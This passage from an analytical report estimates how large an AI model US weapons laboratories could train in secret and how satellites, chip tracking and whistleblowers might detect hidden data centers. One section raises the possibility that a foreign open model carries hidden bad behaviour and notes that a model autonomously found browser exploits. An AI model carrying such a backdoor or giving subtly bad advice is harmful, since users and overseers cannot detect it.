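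The weapons programs would also want their share of the machine. The result falls in proportion to both numbers:

| Share of peak speed achieved | Whole machine | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 28% | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

Livermore could make up for using a smaller share of El Capitan by training for longer. Half the machine for 180 days provides the same total computation as all of it for 90, though the model would be finished three months later. With the whole machine for a year, the laboratory could reach about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but weapons scientists could not use El Capitan during that time.

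Lower precision would help more. AMD rates the MI300A at 1.96 petaflops for 8-bit work, twice its 16-bit speed. If Livermore could do nearly all the arithmetic in 8 bits without making the model worse, and the chips still achieved 35 percent of their rated speed, the 90-day total would rise to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Some developers train this way, but it takes skill because rounding errors can make a run fail.

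### Solstice, Mission and the smaller machines

Solstice, the 100,000-chip machine that Nvidia and Oracle are to build at Argonne, would support a much larger run. If it gets Rubin chips, at 4 petaflops each, the same assumptions give 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Nvidia delivers the Blackwell chips named in the original announcement, which run at about 2.5 petaflops, the total is 6.8 × 10²⁶. Any share Oracle kept for its own customers would reduce either total.

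The Rubin figure may be too low. According to a comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, Nvidia designed Rubin to favor 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer using 8 bits would get more than twice the 16-bit total.

Mission is a classified machine planned for Los Alamos. Its chip count is not public, so people outside the project cannot calculate how large a training run it could support. Every 1,000 Rubin chips would add about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a 90-day run, so Mission would need about 11,000 of them to match El Capitan. If Los Alamos enters Mission in the TOP500, outsiders will probably be able to work out its chip count from the core count, as they can for El Capitan.

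| Machine | AI chips | Peak 16-bit speed | 90-day run at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXA1 HE (France, classified) | About 1,900 | 1.9 exaflops | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Venado (classified) | 2,560 | 2.5 exaflops | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Isambard-AI (Britain, open) | 5,448 | 5.4 exaflops | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| El Capitan (classified) | 44,544 | 44 exaflops | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Solstice with Blackwell (open, planned) | 100,000 | 250 exaflops | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
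| Solstice with Rubin (open, planned) | 100,000 | 400 exaflops | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

El Capitan is the only machine known to be on a classified network today that could pretrain a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a few months.

### How far behind the largest known runs

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it, often by applying the same formula to what they know about a company's chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known run. A newer estimate in Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra higher, at nearly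 10²⁷ FLOP. The article gives this as more than fifty million times the total for GPT-1, which implies at least 9 × 10²⁶.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos may be about as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of around 10²⁷ by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who based it on Anthropic's total computing capacity. The commenter who discussed Rubin's precision reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ by assuming that a company uses 300 megawatts of chips for a three-month run. Both are educated guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They agree partly because they rest on similar assumptions about how many chips the companies have.

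| Model | Estimated training compute | El Capitan's 1.2 × 10²⁶ as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About six times as large |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 30% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9 × 10²⁶ or slightly more | 13% |

El Capitan joined Livermore's classified network in March 2025. A 90-day training run begun on its first day of classified work would have ended in June and used less than a third as much computation as Grok 3, which was released in February. Had the same run finished before Grok 3's release, it would have been larger than any publicly known run. Matching GPT-6 Astra's training run would now take about 22 months on the whole machine, or about 11 with 8-bit training.

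Solstice could match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about 74 days if it had Rubin chips and the Energy Department used all of them. But nobody has announced when Solstice will be finished, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest run a year from now would use several times the compute Solstice could supply in 90 days.

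A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer unusual. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that size by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection's dataset includes only publicly known models, so a secret government model would not appear in it.

### The shrinking government share

El Capitan's chips are each about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the machine is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s. In September 2024, while Livermore was still testing it, xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then. In its survey of AI data centers, it now estimates that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has 1.11 million and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million. El Capitan had 44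 percent of the largest site's capacity in September 2024 and has 4 percent now, about two years later.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that companies own about 80 percent of AI supercomputers and that the government share has declined, but it gives no exact figure for governments. In a newer estimate covering AI chips in general, Epoch AI found that five American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

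Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan would be about 0.2 percent of that, and Solstice, with Rubin chips, about 2 percent. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 40 times El Capitan's capacity, though roughly half of OpenAI's computing went to serving customers.

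Sales figures include undisclosed deliveries to governments. A secret machine of 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of El Capitan, would be only half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. That is well within the uncertainty of the estimate, so the totals cannot rule out such a machine. They are better evidence that no government has secretly bought several million chips, because that would leave an obvious gap between the number sold and the number companies are known to have.

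### What a national project could buy

Governments are behind mainly because they have spent much less. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) considers what would happen if the United States spent as much on AI, relative to its economy, as it once did on the Moon landings. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8 percent of GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4 percent, or $122 billion.

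Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years and puts all the chips into one run of 100 days. They make these assumptions:

- 80 percent of the money goes on hardware.
- In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at 16 bits, the H100's value for money in 2025.
- Each year's chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar than the last, so the three years together buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99, times what the first year's money buys.
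- Training uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed.
- The chips achieve 40 percent of their peak.

The purchases add up to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second at 16 bits. Doubling that for 8-bit work, taking 40 percent and multiplying by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the same assumptions, El Capitan could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so the national project's run would be about 400 times larger.

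The post checks this by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies, which suggests that the country would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It estimates that a government that took control of all of them could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. My formula settings do not matter much here. At 40 percent of 8-bit speed, 27 million H100s give about 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to the 2 × 10²⁹ in the post's headline claim.

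Since July 2025, the supply of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. About 72 percent of the computing sold since 2022 has gone to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If that share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the country had about 14 million then. Epoch AI expected the world total to roughly triple again in 2026, so American data centers have probably passed 27 million about a year earlier than Berg and Ho forecast.

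Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts of electricity looks too low. That is slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant, and they thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But the Abilene site has 824 megawatts of computing equipment for its 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts, before cooling. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's survey have 15.1 gigawatts in total. Newer chips will use less power for the same work, but they would have to be about three times as efficient as Abilene's to bring the total down to 7.4 gigawatts.

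The project would also need an enormous site. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 17 million H100s, roughly 16 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Engineers could divide the run among many sites, but nobody has published a run split on that scale.

Private companies now spend far more than the hypothetical project would. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. In October, Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, those plans come to about three times the annual budget of Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project, and Amazon's alone nearly matches it. Some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and other things besides AI.

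The project's main advantage would therefore be concentration. Companies divide their chips among customers, experiments and several models at once, while a government could put everything into one run. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the companies' computing would by itself bring larger runs forward by about a year. They list several reasons for doubt:

- A war over Taiwan, which might be what prompted the project, would also cut off the supply of chips.
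- Huge orders would push up prices.
- Developers need time to test each increase in scale before attempting the next, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run took longer and needed more staff than expected.

No such project is under way as of December 2026, so the government could no longer complete one by the end of 2027. If their training runs grew fivefold a year from the size of GPT-6 Astra, the companies would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about three years without a government project, provided they had enough money and electricity.

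### Starting from finished weights

A government needs far less computing if it trains an existing model further instead of pretraining its own. Training a model with 500 billion weights once on a secret collection of 100 billion tokens, or about 150 million pages, would take 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A tenth of El Capitan could finish that in a little over two days. Livermore's Matrix, a cluster of 112 H100s on the laboratory's unclassified side, would need about three months. Matrix could repeat the three laboratories' federated training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model in about 12 hours.

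The harder part is making the model better at difficult work. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5, for which it did a great deal of further training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that this kind of training is hard to scale up because it takes time to design the many experiments and collect the large amount of high-quality data it needs. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

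A weapons laboratory would face less commercial pressure, but it would have fewer people to prepare the data because they would need clearances. However, its simulation codes can check some answers automatically, so a model could practice on weapons physics without an expert grading every attempt, though each check might take hours on a supercomputer.

The government would also need weights worth starting from. Using a company's best model requires its consent, as the Pentagon's experience with Anthropic showed, but anyone can download open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, only 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 autonomously found a way to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. An intelligence agency could have that ability without doing any pretraining.

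A US agency would hesitate to put GLM-5.3 on a classified network because its developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company. Z.ai could have trained the model to behave badly in circumstances that testers would not think to try, and inspecting the weights would not reveal this. Removing the network connection would prevent the model from sending secrets out, but it could still give subtly bad advice. The government could instead start with an American open model, which would be somewhat weaker.

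Even so, a half-year lag is much shorter than El Capitan's. The largest model Livermore could pretrain there in 90 days would use less compute than one xAI released 22 months ago. A government with access to open weights would have little reason to pretrain on El Capitan unless it distrusted every available model or wanted one whose origins it fully controlled.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Grok 4's training run was the largest known when xAI released the model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked improvements the other companies had made. A well-designed run on El Capitan might therefore produce a better model than a badly designed run several times its size.

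Developers find these methods by experiment. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, said that a company wants to be sure of its method before it commits to a long pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If Livermore followed that pattern, preparing for a 90-day run on El Capitan would take more than 90 additional days on the machine, and the weapons programs would lose it for more than 180 days in total.

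Livermore could do some of its testing on Tuolumne, a smaller unclassified machine with the same chips, because testing a training method on public text reveals no weapons secrets. But Tuolumne would take over two years to do 90 days of El Capitan's work, so it would suit only small tests.

The government would also need people who knew which experiments to run. Many methods appear in published research and open models' technical reports, but companies keep their newest methods secret. The laboratories could hire researchers who know these methods, though contracts and trade-secret law limit what they may use or share, and their knowledge goes out of date within months.

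### Renting or requisitioning company data centers

Renting would be the quickest way to get enough chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. By the formula, Colossus 1 alone could support a run of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is almost seven times El Capitan's total and close to GPT-6 Astra's. At Anthropic's price, 90 days would cost at most $3.7 billion, about six times what the NNSA paid for El Capitan.

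To rent chips, the government would need an owner with chips to spare as well as the money. Epoch AI reports that demand from AI developers pushed up the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30 percent in 2026. Companies have already promised much of the capacity now under construction to their customers, so the government would have to wait, pay more or persuade another customer to give up its place.

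The government would also have to secure the building, because it would want to guard the weights and the training method even if the training text was public. The owner's technicians replace failed parts every day and know how to keep the cluster running, so the government would need to get them security clearances or train replacements.

If no data center owner would willingly rent to the government, it might try compulsion. Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents invoked more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, to put the project's orders first and to requisition electricity from nearby power plants. The Act is weaker than this suggests, since Congress let its original power to seize property lapse in 1953. It still lets the president require companies to accept government orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities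 for national defense. A president might argue that this covers computing time in a private data center, but the company could challenge the order in court, and the customers it displaced would ask why their service had stopped.

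## The Ypsilanti data center and what outsiders can detect

Since 2024, Los Alamos and the University of Michigan have been preparing a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township, near the university's main campus in Ann Arbor. The weapons laboratory plans to rent from the university rather than from a company, and would use most of the center's capacity. Construction has not begun, but outsiders already know a good deal about the center, and how they found out helps show how people might detect a less public project.

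### The plan

The University of Michigan announced the project on December 5, 2024, in *U-M, Los Alamos National Laboratory to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024). In its own announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory openly described one facility for "federal, classified research" and a separate one for unclassified work by faculty, staff and students.

The University of Michigan puts the federal building at 240,000 square feet and the academic one at about 50,000. The first phase would be 125,000 square feet, according to Gault's *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (2026). The center would open with about 50 megawatts of power and grow to 100 over several years. Los Alamos would get roughly 90 percent of the capacity, so at full size it could have 90 megawatts, three times what El Capitan draws. ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed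 UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) mentions two computers that together need 55 megawatts.

Nobody has announced which chips the center would hold. If Los Alamos filled its 90 megawatts with AI chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's Abilene site, it would have roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling. Those chips could support a 90-day training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the same formula as for El Capitan, a little over twice El Capitan's total. The laboratory would probably need some of that power for weapons simulation, and by 2030 the companies' training runs will be much larger than today's.

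It is unclear who will pay. The university lists $300 million from Los Alamos, $220 million of its own, $630 million that it would arrange to finance and $100 million from the state. But the university's president, Domenico Grasso, wrote to Representative Debbie Dingell in October that Los Alamos had committed no funds. Steven Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said in November that the laboratory would put in no capital at the start but would help to "defray the cost," according to the World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026). The site, which opposes the project, takes this to mean that Los Alamos will pay rent. A Los Alamos spokesperson also told Giella (2026), for *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, that the classified center was not in the NNSA's budget plans for future years.

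A university could therefore build a classified government computing center with borrowed money and a state grant before the center appeared in any federal budget. Congress reviewed El Capitan's cost year by year, but it might have little to review in Michigan until Los Alamos signed a lease or ordered the computers.

### The fight over the site

The university's regents approved the purchase of 20 acres in October 2024, two months before the public announcement, and of another 124 acres in June 2025. As a state institution, the university pays no property tax and is exempt from local zoning rules, so the township could not simply refuse the project. Jimmie Wilson, who represents Ypsilanti in the state legislature, accused the university of buying the land "quietly." In June 2026, Democrats in the Michigan House introduced legislation to end the exemption.

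The township has more influence over water. In April its utilities authority imposed a 12-month moratorium on service to data centers, and the university threatened legal action, according to Gault's *University of Michigan Mailer* (2026). The university estimates that the full-size center could use up to 650,000 gallons a day, though it is now considering reclaimed wastewater and a closed cooling system that would use far less. Residents also object to the noise, the demand for electricity and the link to nuclear weapons. The United Tribes of Michigan wants the university to consult it about burial sites in the area. The electricians' union supports the project because it expects about 300 construction jobs.

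The university chose the larger parcel in August, while township officials complained that far too many details were secret, Gardner (2026) reported in *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*. On November 19 the regents voted 7–1 to approve up to $785 million for construction. Paul Brown, who cast the dissenting vote, had said in August that the university had not talked properly with the people most affected. The township says it will sue, according to Samilton (2026) in *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*.

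In early December 2026 the project has the regents' approval but no binding commitment from its main tenant. Los Alamos says everything it does there will need a separate agreement. Environmental studies run until March 2027, a month before the water moratorium is due to end. The university hopes to start building in late 2027 and expects to begin operations in 2030, though Giella gives 2031.

### How the facts came out

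Los Alamos had to brief a state board early on because the project needed Michigan's money. Charlie Nakhleh, a Los Alamos official, helped brief the Michigan Strategic Fund (2024), which approved the $100 million grant five days after the public announcement. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency then described the grant as helping to pay for at least two computing facilities, one of them for Los Alamos.

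At an open house in January 2026, a reporter for The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the center for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," Fitch replied, according to the newspaper's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center* (2026). Michigan News Source reported that Fitch also told the Daily that one of the computers would process "secret restricted data."

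In June, Dingell (2026) asked the university and the laboratory for specific answers about the project and for a real public town hall. Grasso (2026) and the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, were vaguer than Fitch in their reply, writing that research at the center "could also address needs" of the laboratory's nuclear deterrence mission. On its website, the university assures neighbors that facilities handling sensitive information are at specialized federal sites and not at universities, but it also lists classified research among the purposes of the federal building.

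| What became public | Who disclosed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A computing center with a classified part | The university and Los Alamos | December 2024 |
| A state grant, partly for a Los Alamos facility | Michigan Strategic Fund | December 2024 |
| Nuclear weapons research; one computer for Secret Restricted Data | Fitch, answering a student reporter | January 2026 |
| Power of 50 megawatts, growing to 100 | Grasso and Mason, in a letter to Dingell | By July 2026 |
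| No money committed by Los Alamos | Grasso, in a second letter to Dingell | October 2026 |
| No place in the NNSA's budget plans | A Los Alamos spokesperson, to Newsweek | November 2026 |
| Chips, suppliers, secret workloads | Nobody | Not public |

The last row may be empty partly because Los Alamos has not decided. Grasso and Mason wrote that the laboratory had not finalized or budgeted for its plans beyond its next machine.

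Most of these disclosures came because the project needed something from others. The university needed a grant and water, and a member of Congress could insist on answers for her constituents. A government building on its own land with its own money would have to explain much less, and officials who wanted to hide a project would not choose a site that needed a vote at a public meeting. The Michigan case therefore shows how much becomes public about an announced classified project, but it is weak evidence about one that officials try to hide.

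### Looking for data centers from outside

Epoch AI runs the best-known public effort to find large AI data centers. It lists candidate sites from public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the most useful feature in the images because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of.

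*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce an AI treaty, reports that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The total is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI gives about the same figure in that unit. Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. The share it has located may have grown. The sites in its survey now have enough power for more than ten million H100-equivalents, although the world's stock of chips has also grown quickly.

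This method should work less well on government sites than on company ones, because a federal building on federal land does not generally need a county permit and companies do not issue press releases about classified contracts. Satellite images are equally useful for both.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. In Clymer's test, the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Cooling equipment also helps explain a limit near that size, because large cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts and few small buildings have them. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 200,000 square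 feet have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of the rest. A row of towers beside a building of about 20,000 square feet is therefore conspicuous. Data centers too small for such towers use the same kinds of cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings.

The threshold is approximate. The four data centers that the program missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites that draw between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

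Identifying a building as a data center does not show that it does AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw as much as 500 megawatts. Electricity records don't show AI work either, since a smelter or a chemical plant can use as much power around the clock as a data center.

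### Counting the missing chips

Analysts can also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be by tracing chips to their owners. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and to unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

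The limit, "on the order of a million" chips, is a judgment about how far more tracing would get. It assumes that the production total is accurate, and a 5 percent error there would add or remove a million chips. It also assumes that a chip with a known owner is not in a hidden cluster, which is the weakest assumption for this report's question. Amazon owns the chips in the classified clouds it runs for the government, so an analyst would count them as traced without knowing where they are or who uses them.

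Even if the limit is right, a million H100-equivalents could support a 90-day run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But the missing chips are almost certainly spread among many owners. A single cluster of a million would need about 800 megawatts at Abilene's ratio, before cooling, and a site that size would be very hard to miss. Chip counts therefore work best with satellite images, because the counts limit the total number of missing chips and the images make it unlikely that most of them are in one place.

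Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments should rely mainly on tracking chips. They point out that covert data centers may be difficult to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. A tracking system would follow each chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

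No such public register exists. An agreement would also have to deal with the millions of chips already sold, with governments declaring them and inspectors counting them.

### Whether a large site could stay hidden

The argument that nobody can hide a frontier-scale site is based on its size. By the formula, matching GPT-6 Astra's training run in 90 days would take about 330,000 H100-equivalents. At Abilene's ratio, those chips would need about 270 megawatts before cooling, 27 times the satellite detection threshold. The site's builders and suppliers would also know about it.

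Koopmanschap and Barten accept part of this argument. They think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out that a state could hide one of 10,000 to 100,000. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about detection in general. They worry that developers could link several sites of about 5,000 chips each for one large training run, in which case inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Nobody has yet published a run split across sites at the scale of today's largest.

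People disagree partly because they have different sites in mind. Clymer tested the program on known data centers, so the results do not show how well it would work on a building that doesn't look like one. Nobody has published a test on sites that a state had tried to hide, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say it is very uncertain how much concealment could achieve.

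The table applies these estimates to machines of different sizes. Its power figure for 100,000 H100s is based on Nvidia's eight-chip server, which can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| | H100-equivalents | Power | Compared with the 10-megawatt threshold | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite threshold | 10,000 | 10 MW | Equal | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Machine of El Capitan's size | 44,000 | 30 MW | 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
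| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 130 MW | 13 times | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Enough to match GPT-6 Astra in 90 days | 330,000 | 270 MW | 27 times | 9 × 10²⁶ |

Satellites could easily detect a machine of El Capitan's size in an ordinary data center. If a government tried to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate suggests that it might or might not be found. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would need more power than the whole Ypsilanti center at full size, and would be near the top of the range in which they think concealment is possible. Even so, it could support a training run only 30 percent as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The sites whose detection is most uncertain are therefore well below the current frontier.

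Detection may become harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better algorithms will lower the computing needed for a given capability and that better chips will fit it into smaller buildings. A model that needs a 270-megawatt site today might need a much smaller one in a few years. It would no longer be a frontier model, but it would be as capable as it is now.

The three main detection methods also differ in whose cooperation they need, if anyone's. Satellite operators need no permission from the country below, aircraft need access to its airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires the utility's help. A foreign intelligence service can use satellites and perhaps some of the other methods. A citizens' group in the country can buy satellite images and request public records, but the government decides what those records include.

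### What a building does not show

Even a perfect search for data centers would reveal only that a building exists and roughly how much power it has. Livermore publishes both facts for El Capitan, and the University of Michigan has published both for Ypsilanti. But they don't show who uses the computers or for what. A 90-megawatt federal building in Michigan would look the same from above whether Los Alamos used it to simulate warheads or to train a language model.

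Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as separate problems. Once inspectors know about a facility, they have to make sure nobody uses it to break the agreement. The proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would do this with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of part of the declared work to check that the results match. They think these measures would be technically sufficient, because inspectors who remained unsure could have the power cut off. But their analysis leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, which may be decisive at a weapons laboratory. An inspector who could see what El Capitan was computing might also see nuclear weapons secrets, and no US government is likely to give a foreign inspector that access.

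Methods that reveal less information are also poorly suited to weapons laboratories. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting," in which an operator records what its chips have done to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. El Capitan could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year of training. Even if Livermore could prove that weapons simulations took up 95 percent of that time, the remaining 5 percent would be enough for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European Union's threshold. To rule out such a run, Livermore would have to account for its computing time very precisely, and most of that accounting would concern secret work.

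Another proposal is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. They could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not take part efficiently in a large training run. The same limit would cripple El Capitan's weapons simulations, which also have to exchange data constantly across thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart also do not expect power use alone to be a reliable way to tell workloads apart when a well-funded state wants to mislead the observer.

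### What could reveal the use

Without inspections, outsiders would have to rely on people and indirect evidence. Chip orders are the most concrete evidence, but how much they reveal depends on the buyer. Los Alamos has an obvious reason to order thousands of Rubin chips, since it has announced two supercomputers that use them. The same order from an agency that runs no simulations would suggest secret AI work much more strongly. A laboratory could also train a model on a machine it already owns without ordering any chips.

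Hiring could reveal more about the center's purpose. Relatively few people have managed a large pretraining run, and most of them have public careers, so a group of them leaving for a weapons laboratory would attract attention, much as the silence of nuclear physicists did in 1942. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring where researchers work, while six include satellites. Hiring would reveal least about a project that started from a company's finished weights, because the laboratories' own staff could fine-tune them. General job figures reveal very little. The University of Michigan expects its center to bring more than 200 research positions, but that number doesn't show how many would involve AI.

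Leaks from former officials and an unprotected drive exposed the NSA's secret computers, but the Oak Ridge program and WindsorGreen took eight years or more to become public. A leak about an AI model that came eight years late would describe a model that was long obsolete. It could help voters judge what their government had done, but it would not help a rival or a regulator respond in time.

Whistleblowers could be faster. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective, noting strong precedents for such programs. Five of the eight proposals include legal protection for whistleblowers. Satellite images can show a building, but an employee can also explain the purpose of the work inside. However, a small project has fewer people who might come forward. Under US secrecy law, an employee with a clearance can take a complaint to an inspector general or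 to the congressional intelligence committees, but not to a reporter. The complaint might therefore go no further than the few legislators who already receive secret briefings. The United States would have to change its law before Livermore's staff could lawfully tell an international inspectorate anything classified.

A model is also easier to notice once people use it. Each office that received it would need accounts, instructions and technical support. References to the model might appear in a job advertisement, a contract for user training or an official's remarks at a conference. The government could make such references less revealing by presenting the model as a version of a company's product, which would be plausible because the government already uses several such products.

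The model's effects would be harder to interpret. If a state's hackers suddenly became much more effective, outsiders might suspect a secret model, but the hackers could also be using a public one. Freely available models can already find serious software flaws, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and companies supply stronger ones. Investigators might be able to show that the hackers had used AI but not who had trained it.
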